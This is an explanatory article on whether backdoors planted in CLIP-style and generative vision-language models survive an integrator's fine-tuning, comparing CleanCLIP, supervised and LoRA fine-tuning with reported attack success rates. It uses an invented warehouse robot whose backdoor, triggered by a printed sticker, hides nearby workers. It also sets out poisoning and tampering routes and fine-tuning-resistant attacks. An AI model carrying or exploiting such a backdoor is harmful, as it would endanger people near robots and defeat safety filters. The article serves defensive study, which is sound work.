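# Do backdoors in vision-language models survive an integrator's fine-tuning? CleanCLIP and other cleansing methods

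## Backdoors, fine-tuning and the integrator's position

A backdoor is behaviour implanted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, object or phrase. The model works normally on all other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. The risk grows when one organisation trains a model and another uses it, which is now common. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the software company Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 on another developer's model, Kimi K2.5.

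A company in Cursor's position is an integrator, meaning that it adapts a model made by others to a site or product and deploys it. This usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on the integrator's own data. Fine-tuning does not necessarily erase a backdoor that an attacker has hidden in the model, though some integrators assume it does. The result depends on which of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) fine-tuning changes, and on whether the new data causes training to change the ones that carry the backdoor.

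### A warehouse robot

Suppose an integrator equips warehouses with mobile robots. It downloads a vision-language model (VLM), which relates images to text, and fine-tunes it on photographs of the site that its staff have labelled. In operation, the VLM receives camera frames and returns labels such as "person nearby" or "open liquid". A separate program, the safety filter, turns these labels into limits on the robot, such as a low top speed near people or a ban on tilting an open container. The filter checks each motion command against those limits and corrects any command that would break one.

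The example is invented, but researchers have built systems much like it. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024), a language model receives a list of the objects in the scene and the object in the robot's grip, and returns a list of unsafe conditions. The filter turns that list into limits on the robot's motion, such as blocking rotation of the gripper or slowing its approach to certain objects. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) starts from a VLM's judgement of which things in view are safe. Software projects that judgement onto a map of the workspace and computes a barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive wherever the robot at position x is safe. The controller must keep h(x) from going negative. Filters of this type can have mathematical guarantees, but these cover only the constraints that reach the filter.

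Suppose the downloaded VLM has a backdoor triggered by a certain printed sticker. When the sticker is in view, the model omits the label "person nearby". The filter still works as designed, but without the label it treats the aisle as empty even when someone is there. No component reports an error, and the logs look the same as they would if the aisle were empty.

### How the models work

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images to captions. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, an embedding. CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so that the dot product of two embeddings measures how closely they point the same way. Training proceeds in batches of N images with their N captions. For image j, with embedding I_j, and caption embeddings T_1 to T_N, the loss is

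−log [ exp(I_j · T_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(I_j · T_k / τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, sets how heavily small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the image lies closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1 captions in the batch. A matching term compares each caption with all the images, and the full loss averages the two. This is a contrastive loss: it pulls matching pairs together in the embedding space and pushes mismatched pairs apart.

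To classify an image, a user writes one caption per label, such as "a photo of a person beside a shelf", and picks the caption whose embedding lies closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no labelled images. Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in this matching. If enough training pairs join the sticker to captions about empty aisles, the easiest way to lower the loss is to place every image with the sticker near "empty aisle", whatever else the image shows.

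A generative VLM writes text about an image instead of choosing among captions. It has a vision encoder, a language model, and a small network between them, called an adapter, projector or merger, that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process alongside words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many backdoor studies use, takes its vision encoder from CLIP (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). Qwen3-VL, a newer open family from Alibaba, has the same three parts. Its merger compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and extra connections carry features from three depths of the vision encoder into the first three layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Whoever builds a generative VLM on an existing encoder therefore inherits that encoder's faults, including any backdoor.

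A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs robot movements. Designs differ mainly in the action head, the part that produces the movement. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compares several. Some models write actions as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model writes words. Others attach a small network that predicts continuous values directly. Still others add a larger module, an action expert, that refines random noise into a trajectory. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that in two current models with action experts, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the expert receives the scene only through the VLM's embeddings. An error in those embeddings carries over into the motion, because the expert has no other view of the scene with which to correct it.

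### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

For a backdoored model, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, and clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger. In the warehouse case, ASR is the share of images showing both a person and the sticker in which the model omits "person nearby". A well-made backdoor combines an ASR close to 100% with a clean accuracy close to that of a model without the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small text example of a model that normally answers factual questions correctly, but agrees with whatever wrong answer the user suggests when a certain phrase precedes the question. The backdoor leaves its clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%.

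The definition of attack success rate (ASR) varies with the task. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) excludes images that truly belong to the attacker's target class from the ASR calculation, because classifying them correctly would otherwise count as a successful attack.

An ASR also needs a baseline, because models sometimes misbehave without any trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on generative VLMs, therefore measures the unwanted behaviour with and without the trigger. One of its attacks tried to make LLaVA-1.5 comply with harmful requests whenever a small patch appeared in the image. The resulting model complied in 32.3% of cases with the patch and 26.1% without it, so the trigger added only 6.2 percentage points. Similarly, a warehouse model that normally overlooks one worker in twenty would show an "ASR" of about 5% for any harmless sticker.

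### Two ways in

An attacker can poison the training data. Makers of VLMs collect millions of image-caption pairs from the web, and the attacker plants some pairs in which the trigger accompanies a false caption. The attacker does not control the training that follows, and the maker publishes the model unaware of the backdoor. Very few poisoned pairs may be enough. Bansal and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 3 million pairs, of which 75 were poisoned, and measured an ASR of 95%.

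An attacker can instead tamper with a finished model by downloading a public checkpoint (the file of trained weights), training the backdoor into it, and uploading the result under a plausible name. Bansal and colleagues carried out the training step on a public CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs. They fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and reached an ASR of 94.6%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. An integrator who tested the altered model on its own images would hardly notice a drop that small.

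The two routes call for different precautions. An integrator that verifies its file is identical to the one the original maker published rules out tampering in between, but learns nothing about the maker's training data. Tampering also gives the attacker more freedom, because someone who controls the training can choose the loss and which weights to change, and can simulate the integrator's likely fine-tuning before releasing the model. In both cases the integrator's own site images are clean, and the open question is what training on them does to an existing backdoor.

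### What fine-tuning changes

"Fine-tuning" covers very different procedures, which vary in the loss they use and the weights the integrator updates.

| Kind of fine-tuning | Weights that change | Weights that stay as downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All of them | None |
| Supervised on labels (CLIP) | The vision encoder and a new classifier on top of it | The text encoder, which drops out of use |
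| Classifier only | The new classifier | The whole encoder |
| Adapter-only (generative VLM) | The adapter between vision encoder and language model | The vision encoder and the language model |
| Adapter and language model | Both of these | The vision encoder |
| Low-rank (LoRA) | Small extra matrices beside selected layers | The original matrices |

Full fine-tuning of CLIP can keep the contrastive loss and train on new image-caption pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on labels replaces that loss with the standard classification loss, which compares the predicted label with the correct one and uses no captions. Adapter-only training takes little compute, and VLM developers use it too. The first stage of Qwen3-VL's training adjusted only the merger, and later stages adjusted every weight.

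Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each selected weight matrix W in place and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are all that training adjusts. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million entries, while an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The addition still alters what the layer computes, so LoRA can change behaviour a good deal, but only along a limited number of directions. (The "adapters" of LoRA are unrelated to the adapter that joins vision encoder and language model.)

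For generative VLMs, *BackdoorVLM* describes training the adapter and language model while freezing the vision encoder as common practice. An integrator who does this leaves the encoder unchanged, and the encoder can hold a backdoor. In one of the benchmark's experiments, 5% of the training data was poisoned and only the vision encoder was trained. The model then gave a fixed refusal in 99.8% of cases when the image contained the trigger. When only the language model was trained, the rate was 99.6%. Making the model name the wrong object, which is closer to the warehouse case, was harder. ASR was 41% when only the encoder was trained, 64% when only the language model was trained and 77% when all weights were trained. A backdoor can therefore be in the encoder, the language model or both, and the integrator does not know which.

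### Why forgetting is not automatic

A linear model with one special input is enough to show how a backdoor can outlast fine-tuning. Let x be the ordinary features of an image, such as shapes and colours, and let t be 1 if the sticker is in view and 0 if it is not. The model computes a score for "person nearby",

s = w·x + b·t

and outputs the label when s is above zero. Suppose that a worker in the picture gives w·x = 4 and that the attacker has set b = −10. Without the sticker the score is 4 and the label appears. With the sticker it is −6 and the label is gone.

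The integrator now fine-tunes on clean images. Writing ℓ for the loss and ℓ′ for its slope with respect to the score, the gradients, which determine how far each step of training moves a weight, are

∂ℓ/∂w = ℓ′·x  and  ∂ℓ/∂b = ℓ′·t.

No site image contains the sticker, so t = 0 and the gradient on b is exactly zero for every image in every pass through the data. Training may change w considerably, but it leaves b unchanged because b never contributes to an error. Better testing on clean data does not reveal the backdoor either. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that when the poison lies in a direction that clean data never uses, the poisoned linear model and the clean one behave identically on clean data.

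Only weight decay still acts on b. This is a routine part of training that pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, whatever the data. In AdamW, the widely used training algorithm that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced, decay works separately from the gradient. The standard PyTorch version multiplies each weight at every step by 1 − (learning rate × decay coefficient), as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) sets out. Bansal and colleagues' default cleansing run gives realistic values for the rest: 100,000 pairs in batches of 64 for 10 passes, which makes 15,625 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. For the decay coefficient one can assume 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as typical for language models. Then

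(1 − 0.00001 × 0.1)^15,625 ≈ 0.984.

About 98% of b remains after it moves from −10 to −9.84, and the sticker still hides the worker. This calculation holds the learning rate constant. Bansal and colleagues let it fall gradually towards zero, which would leave about 99% of b. Halving b by decay alone would take roughly 690,000 steps, or 44 such runs. A learning rate a hundred times higher would cut b to about a fifth of its value in a single run, but it can also destroy much of the capability the integrator downloaded the model for.

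Even in this model, fine-tuning can defeat the backdoor. If it raises w·x for workers from 4 to above 9.84, a worker keeps the correct label when the sticker is present. If some site photographs happen to contain the sticker next to correctly labelled workers, t is no longer always zero, and training starts to correct b.

Real networks have no separate weight reserved for the trigger, so a model with one more layer is a better guide to how fine-tuning affects it. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a model with output v·Bx, where a matrix B turns the input x into features and a vector v turns the features into the output. Let u be a direction that is absent from the training data, as the sticker is. The paper shows that gradient updates leave Bu, the features that u produces, unchanged. But v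 changes because every image uses it, so v·Bu, the trigger's effect on the output, also changes, even though no training image contained the trigger. The argument gives no reason to expect this effect to shrink rather than grow.

In a deep network the overlap goes further. A sticker has edges and colours, and the units that respond to them respond to shelves and safety vests too. Clean training therefore moves weights on which the backdoor depends. Zhan and colleagues write the effect of one small step of clean training as

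new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G_bd · G_cl)

where the backdoor loss is low when the trigger works well, η is the learning rate, and G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the backdoor loss and of the ordinary loss on clean data. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, clean training erodes the backdoor. If they agree, it strengthens it. In the linear model, site images of workers push the score for "person nearby" up, with or without the sticker, and so work against the attacker. Images of empty aisles push it down and can work in the attacker's favour. The integrator cannot calculate the product for its own model, because G_bd requires knowing the trigger. The formula also describes a single step, and both gradients change as training goes on.

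Measurements on language models confirm that clean training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Zhan and colleagues gave three coding models a backdoor with an ASR of 100%, then fine-tuned them on clean examples for 3,000 steps, which reduced the ASR to 8%, 20% and 7%. Even 7% would be far too high for a robot working near people.

Fine-tuning that preserves a model's original abilities seems to preserve its backdoor too. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a small language model with a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. Updating all weights on unrelated tasks lowered the ASR to 67% and accuracy on the original task to 81%. Freezing part of the weights largely preserved that accuracy and kept the ASR at 100%. Updating all weights but mixing in clean examples of the original task gave about 88% accuracy and an ASR of 100%. These results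 come from one model and one unusually persistent backdoor, but they are a concern for integrators, who generally choose a fine-tuning method because it preserves what the model could already do.

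## The CleanCLIP experiment: which kinds of fine-tuning removed the trigger

Bansal and colleagues ran the central experiments on fine-tuning and backdoors in CLIP, and presented them in 2023 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. A 2026 survey, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, counts the work among the first to study the threat systematically and propose a defence. The team trained several poisoned CLIP models, fine-tuned each in different ways, and measured how often the trigger still worked.

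Further training on clean data with CLIP's own loss left the backdoor almost intact. CleanCLIP, the team's cleansing method, removed most of it. Supervised fine-tuning on labelled images seemed to remove all of it, even though it has no step aimed at backdoors. The supervised result matters most to integrators, because many of them do similar fine-tuning anyway.

### The two losses

CleanCLIP fine-tunes a model with two losses at once. The first, L_CLIP, is CLIP's original contrastive loss, which matches images with captions in both directions. The second is a self-supervised loss. It has the same form, but it compares each image only with images and each caption only with captions. For a batch of N pairs, let I′_j be the embedding of an altered copy of image j, and T′_j the embedding of an altered copy of caption j. Then

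L_SS = −(1/2N) { Σ_j log [ exp(I_j · I′_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(I_j · I′_k / τ) ] + Σ_j log [ exp(T_j · T′_j / τ) / Σ_k exp(T_j · T′_k / τ) ] }

This loss is low when every image lies close to its own altered copy and far from the copies of other images, and likewise for captions. CleanCLIP minimises the weighted sum

L = λ1 · L_CLIP + λ2 · L_SS

with both weights set to 1 by default.

One training step runs as follows:

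1. The program draws 64 clean image-caption pairs.
2. It makes an altered copy of each image with AutoAugment, a standard collection of distortions such as rotations and colour shifts. It alters each caption with EDA, which swaps, inserts and deletes words and replaces some with synonyms.
3. The image encoder embeds the 64 images and their copies, and the text encoder does the same for the captions.
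4. The program fills three tables of similarities, each 64 by 64: images against captions, images against altered images, and captions against altered captions. The correct matches lie on the diagonal of each table.
5. It computes the two losses from these tables, adds them with their weights, and adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower the sum.

### Why self-supervision might break the link

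The backdoor links the two modalities by placing images with the trigger near captions about the attacker's target in the embedding space. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that the self-supervised loss could weaken this link because it trains the image encoder without captions. Under that loss, an image's position depends on how it compares with other images, so associating the trigger with a word does not help reduce the loss.

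The argument is incomplete, since the clean images contain no trigger. The effect must come through weights that the encoder uses for both the trigger and ordinary image features. The altered copies are one plausible cause, because the encoder has to rely on content that survives rotation or recolouring to keep a photograph close to its altered copy. This may reduce the influence of any one small pattern.

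Another part of the explanation may be how hard each loss pushes. For one image, the slope of the contrastive loss with respect to the similarity with caption k is

(p_k − y_k) / τ

where p_k is the share of the total that caption k receives (the fraction inside the logarithm), and y_k is 1 for the image's own caption and 0 for the rest. The clean pairs in the main experiment came from the same collection on which the model had already trained for 64 passes. If the model gives the right caption a share of 0.95, the slope is only −0.05/τ, and training barely moves the weights. The self-supervised loss is new to the model. If the right copy starts with a share of 0.5, the slope is ten times as large. These shares are invented for illustration, and the paper does not report the gradients.

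The CleanCLIP paper reports how far the trigger moved the embeddings of 500 ImageNet photographs. It measures the distance between each image's embeddings with and without the trigger as 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity), which is 0 if the trigger changes nothing and 2 if the two embeddings are at right angles. The average distance was 0.4 in a CLIP model without a backdoor and 1.62 in the poisoned model. CleanCLIP reduced it to 0.57, so the cleansed encoder again placed triggered images mostly by their real content.

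CleanCLIP depends on clean data as well as on its combined loss, since self-supervision did not help much while the poison was still in the training data. When the team trained on the poisoned data with the combined loss from the start, ASR stayed between 88% and 99% for three of the four triggers.

### Four triggers and one target

Each model had a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, as its vision encoder and a transformer as its text encoder. The models trained on Conceptual Captions 3M, about 3 million image-caption pairs from the web. For each model, 1,500 of the pairs, or 0.05%, carried a trigger. The target class was always "banana", one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

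The BadNet trigger was a 16-by-16-pixel square of random noise at a random place in the image. It covers about 0.5% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. The name comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made a traffic-sign detector read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow sticky note was on them. Of the four triggers, BadNet is closest to the printed sticker in the warehouse example.

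The Blended trigger covers the whole picture, making each pixel 80% original image and 20% noise. WaNet bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber, without adding a pattern. For all three triggers, the attacker replaces the caption with one about a banana, so anyone who compares the poisoned images with their captions can see that they do not match.

The label-consistent trigger avoids this. It is also a patch of noise, but the attacker adds it only to images whose captions already mention bananas and leaves the captions unchanged, so every poisoned pair looks correct. The attack works because the patch appears with the word "banana" far more often than with any other.

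To clean the models, the team used 100,000 clean pairs, about 3.3% of the same collection. They then tested each model on ImageNet's validation images and counted how many non-banana images with the trigger it classified as bananas.

### What each treatment left behind

| Treatment | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18–19% |
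| Plain contrastive fine-tuning | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | about 18% |
| Self-supervised loss alone | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11–13% |
| CleanCLIP (both losses) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18–19% |
| Supervised, whole vision encoder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 40–41% |

The first four columns of figures give the ASR. Clean accuracy is zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, except in the last row, where the model was trained on ImageNet labels, so its accuracy is not comparable with the others.

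Plain contrastive fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs for ten passes lowered the BadNet trigger's success rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. This result should worry integrators who continue CLIP's training on their own captions. Clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the backdoor before or after fine-tuning.

The self-supervised loss alone brought the ASR of every trigger below 1%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. That loss does not keep images close to their captions, so the encoders drift apart. Bansal and colleagues attribute the low ASR partly to this drift, which removed the false link along with many of the true ones. CleanCLIP keeps the contrastive loss to prevent the drift, but its ASR is higher.

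An ASR of 10% is a large improvement on 99.9%, but one triggered image in ten still fools the model. The exact figures are also uncertain, because the paper gives one value per setting with no measure of spread. It reports CleanCLIP's ASR on the Blended trigger as 9.8% in one place and 7.2% in another, apparently for the same settings.

The ASR that remains after CleanCLIP depends partly on the method's settings. Each increase in λ2, from 0.5 up to 8, lowered the ASR of the Blended trigger with little effect on accuracy. With λ2 at 8, the BadNet ASR was 7.7% for a model with 1,500 poisoned pairs in its training data, 3.7% for one with 300 and 2.4% for one with 75. The share of poisoned data also mattered. When the 1,500 poisoned pairs were in a collection of only 500,000, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 24.7%, which the higher λ2 reduced to 14%. An integrator does not know how much poison the original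 maker's data contained, and so cannot tell which of these figures applies.

### A stronger model

A zero-shot accuracy of 19% is too low for most products, so the team also tried CleanCLIP on OpenAI's public CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs. They first planted a BadNet backdoor in the model, then fine-tuned it on 250,000 clean pairs. This lowered the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and the accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. The original model classified none of the triggered images as bananas, so the remaining 17% is all due to the backdoor. It is higher than the 10.5% ASR on the model trained on 3 million pairs.

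The paper does not report a figure for plain contrastive fine-tuning of this stronger model, but Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) do in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They poisoned OpenAI's CLIP in the same way and tested both treatments. Plain fine-tuning lowered the BadNet ASR from 96.7% to 64.6%, and CleanCLIP lowered it to 17.3%, almost the same as the earlier result. The Blended ASR fell from 97.7% to 49.8% with plain fine-tuning and to 18.6% with CleanCLIP. A fourth attack, TrojanVQA, designed for models that answer questions about images, was harder to remove. Its ASR was still 82.1% after plain fine-tuning and 49.8% after CleanCLIP.

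Plain fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more here than in the original experiment, where it had almost no effect. The most likely reason is that the models trained on 3 million pairs had learned the backdoor throughout pre-training, over 64 passes, while the OpenAI model had learned it in a short round of fine-tuning at the end. If so, a backdoor added to a finished model is easier to weaken than one learned from poisoned pre-training data. No experiment here isolates that difference, since the OpenAI model had also trained on far more data. Zhu and colleagues add that a low ASR does not necessarily mean the backdoor is gone, because slightly altered triggers often worked again after cleaning.

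### Less data, and different data

With 10,000 clean image-caption pairs, CleanCLIP left the BadNet ASR at 53%. The ASR was still 50.3% with 50,000 pairs and fell to 10.5% with 100,000, but few integrators have that many clean captioned images of their site. For the label-consistent trigger, which is also a patch, the ASR at the same three sizes was 27.5%, 20.3% and 11.1%. The two triggers that spread over the whole image took far less data to suppress. With 10,000 pairs, the ASR was 5.9% for Blended and 0.2% for WaNet.

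The visible patches, which a person would notice most easily, were the hardest to remove. This is a problem for robots because an attacker can print a patch and stick it on a shelf much more easily than they can slightly warp the whole camera image from outside.

The runs with fewer pairs also had fewer training steps. By default, every run made ten passes over its data, so a run with 10,000 pairs had a tenth as many steps as one with 100,000. The experiment therefore does not show whether the smaller runs failed because their data had too little variety or because they trained too little. An integrator with few images could make more passes, but the paper reports no results on how much that would help.

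The source of the clean data also mattered. The team repeated the cleaning with 100,000 pairs from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and again with 100,000 from SBU Captions, a set of captioned photographs from the web.

| Trigger | No cleaning | CleanCLIP with MSCOCO | CleanCLIP with SBU Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.9% | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 0% | 19.7% |
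| WaNet | 99.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 83.6% | 6.0% | 0.04% |

The averages, 9.8% and 6.9%, are similar to those for the original collection, but the individual results are not. MSCOCO removed Blended completely and left nearly a third of BadNet, while SBU Captions did roughly the opposite. The paper does not explain why. An integrator who does not know the trigger cannot tell which dataset would remove it.

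These runs also used stronger settings, with λ2 at 8 and a learning rate of 0.0005, fifty times the default. Clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 15%. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the datasets, though the high learning rate could have contributed. They say these settings gave their best results. An integrator can't choose settings by measuring the ASR after each attempt, as a researcher who planted the trigger can, and so should expect somewhat worse results than those in the table.

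### Does the supervised result cover a site dataset?

Supervised fine-tuning appears to work far better than these methods. The team trained the vision encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, for ten passes with the standard classification loss. ASR fell to 0% for three triggers and 0.2% for the fourth. It stayed at about 0% regardless of how many poisoned pairs the model had been trained on. An integrator who labels photographs of its warehouse and fine-tunes on them might conclude that the backdoor is gone.

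That conclusion depends first on which weights the integrator trains. In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues froze the poisoned encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, again with clean ImageNet labels. The ASR for BadNet was 89.8%, and results for the other triggers were similar. Clean accuracy was about 40%, nearly the same as after training the whole encoder, so the two procedures would look alike in an integrator's tests even though the trigger still usually worked after training only the classifier. When the team ran CleanCLIP on the encoder before training the classifier, the ASR was 3.7%.

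*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) explains why the frozen encoder is the problem. It reproduced five CLIP backdoors and swapped the encoders of poisoned and clean models. For three of the five, a poisoned vision encoder with a clean text encoder gave an ASR above 99.9%. The reverse combination gave about 10%, the rate expected without a backdoor, because the test used ten classes and included images of the target class in the count. Supervised fine-tuning discards the text encoder and keeps the vision encoder, which held these three backdoors.

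In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) found the same contrast in smaller image models. They adapted a backdoored encoder to a new set of ten classes. With the encoder frozen, the ASR was 99.8%. Training the whole model for a single pass reduced it to 12.7%. But for another pair of datasets, the backdoor disappeared even with the encoder frozen.

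Having a site dataset does not determine whether the integrator trains the whole encoder. With a few thousand photographs, there are good reasons not to, since full training costs more and may fit the model so closely to the site that it does worse elsewhere. LoRA is a middle option. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) compared it with full fine-tuning over 80 runs on satellite images and pet photographs, and found that LoRA generally preserved much more of CLIP's zero-shot ability. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning also removes backdoors from language models more readily than LoRA does. Neither paper tests LoRA on a backdoored CLIP model, but together they suggest that an integrator who chooses LoRA to preserve the model's abilities loses some of the protection against backdoors seen in the supervised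 fine-tuning result.

The learning rate also affects whether a backdoor survives. The supervised run used a rate of 0.0001, ten times that of the main contrastive runs, so the difference between 0% and 99.8% could come from the loss, the learning rate or both. The paper does not separate their effects. Sha and colleagues varied only the learning rate while fine-tuning small classifiers on their original task. At 0.0001 the ASR remained high after 100 passes, at 0.001 it declined gradually, and at 0.1 the backdoor was gone within one pass, with some loss of accuracy. (They used a different training algorithm, so these rates do not carry over to CLIP.) A high rate does not always remove the backdoor. The MSCOCO run used a higher rate than the supervised run, with the contrastive and self-supervised losses, and BadNet still had an ASR of 29%.

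Supervised fine-tuning with only 5,000 labelled images brought the ASR to 0%, but accuracy was about 13%, lower than the model's zero-shot accuracy before any fine-tuning. With 10,000 images, accuracy was 22%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning under new training, may explain the low ASR at these sizes. A model this inaccurate retains little that a backdoor could exploit, and no integrator would deploy it.

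The supervised runs also used only the models trained on 3 million pairs or fewer, which had few abilities for fine-tuning to damage. The paper contains no supervised run on the 400-million-pair CLIP, the kind of model an integrator would download. An integrator would want to keep that model's abilities and would probably train it more gently. I expect the backdoor would then be more likely to survive, but no one has yet run the experiment.

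The choice of labels also made the test easier. The 1,000 classes included the attacker's target, so the fine-tuning data contained 50 correctly labelled pictures of bananas and 49,950 labelled pictures of other things. A warehouse dataset might have a dozen labels and show a single building. If the attacker targeted one of those labels, for instance by making aisles with people in them look empty, the warehouse data would also contain correct examples of the target, but a much narrower range of everything else.

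Fine-tuning on the narrow range of images from a single site could leave part of a backdoor in place. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that clean fine-tuning on text from a different domain only partly undid a backdoor. It attributes this to the model having learned the trigger phrase in combination with ordinary words from the poisoned dataset, many of which were missing from the clean text. A vision encoder may likewise have learned its trigger in combination with colours and textures that never occur in one warehouse. This is an analogy from language models, and none of the CLIP experiments above tests a dataset as narrow as a single site.

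If the attacker's target is not among the site's labels, the model can no longer give the answer the attacker wanted, but the trigger can still make it give a wrong one. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored network on American traffic signs, then retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, which have different categories, and left the convolutional layers unchanged. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. Retrained the same way, a network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

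The ASR in the CleanCLIP experiments would miss damage of this kind, because it measures only how often the model labels triggered images as bananas. A triggered photograph of a forklift that the model labels as a sofa would not raise it. Supervised fine-tuning produced a lower ASR than CleanCLIP but a larger average distance between clean and triggered embeddings (0.71 compared with 0.57). Fine-tuning on labels rearranges the whole embedding space, so the two distances are not strictly comparable, but they are still a reason to want the accuracy on triggered images, which the paper does not report. That accuracy matters for the warehouse robot because any wrong label that replaces "person nearby" is dangerous, whether or not the attacker chose it.

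The attackers in these experiments did not try to make their backdoors survive fine-tuning. They used four standard trigger patterns and poisoned the training data only by adding pairs to it. Later studies found that CleanCLIP fails on some models with stronger pre-training objectives (*Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (2023)) and against some triggers that attackers optimise to resist cleaning (*BadCLIP* (2024)). *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain fine-tuning and CleanCLIP each fail on at least one of six attacks.

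Training every layer does not reliably stop such attackers either. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, cite an older attack whose ASR fell from 99% to 0% when the user trained all layers, consistent with the supervised result. Their own attack can survive full fine-tuning if the attacker can predict the kind of task and the target class. For a warehouse robot, both the task and a label such as "person nearby" are easy to guess. The integrator's dataset does not affect how carefully an attacker prepared the trigger.

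## Choices made in pre-training: SafeCLIP, and models that CleanCLIP could not clean

An integrator cannot control how the developer trained a model, but the training method can determine whether a backdoor can be removed later. Some developers add a self-supervised loss to pre-training because it makes the model more accurate, and models trained this way seem much harder to clean with CleanCLIP. A developer can also choose a training method that prevents most backdoors from forming.

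### Models pre-trained with self-supervision

Bansal and colleagues developed CleanCLIP on models pre-trained with the contrastive loss alone, so the self-supervised loss that CleanCLIP adds was new to those models. Other models are pre-trained with a self-supervised loss as well, such as SLIP, which adds one on images. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, by Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, tests whether CleanCLIP also works on such models.

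They trained one group of poisoned models with the contrastive loss alone and another with the contrastive and self-supervised losses together. Each group had one model trained on the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions and one trained on 6 million pairs from a larger web collection. They used the BadNet attack from the CleanCLIP experiments, again poisoning 0.05% of the pairs. Self-supervision normally gives higher accuracy, so they picked checkpoints from the second group that roughly matched the first group's ImageNet accuracy, which was 16–17% for the smaller dataset and about 24% for the larger. All four models had an ASR above 99%.

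The team then ran CleanCLIP on each model for 20 passes over 100,000 clean pairs, repeated this with 12 to 23 different learning rates, and measured the accuracy and ASR of the checkpoint from every pass. Cleaning counted as successful if any of these checkpoints had an ASR of 5% or less without a significant loss of accuracy. The table gives the relative change in accuracy for the most accurate checkpoint that met the 5% limit.

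| Poisoned model | Contrastive loss alone | With self-supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs, BadNet | +3% | −17% |
| 6 million pairs, BadNet | +1% | −45% |
| 6 million pairs, label-consistent trigger | +10% | −16% |
| 6 million pairs, vision transformer as image encoder | −30% | −41% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned by fine-tuning | −17% | −33% |

On 6 million pairs, the backdoor was removed from the model trained with the contrastive loss alone without lowering accuracy, which went from 23.8% to 24.0%. The model trained with both losses fell from 23.9% to 13.1%. An integrator would probably reject a model that had lost nearly half its accuracy, or undo the cleaning.

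The models in the last two rows are closest to what an integrator would download, and neither group achieved both a low ASR and little loss of accuracy with CleanCLIP. When Bansal and colleagues cleaned OpenAI's CLIP, it lost little accuracy, but they stopped at an ASR of 17%. Verma and colleagues got the ASR down to 5%, but their model lost about a sixth of its accuracy, even though the poisoning stage had not used self-supervision.

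These figures are also the best case, because the team knew the trigger and could measure the ASR of several hundred checkpoints and pick the best one.

### A few poisoned pairs in the cleaning data

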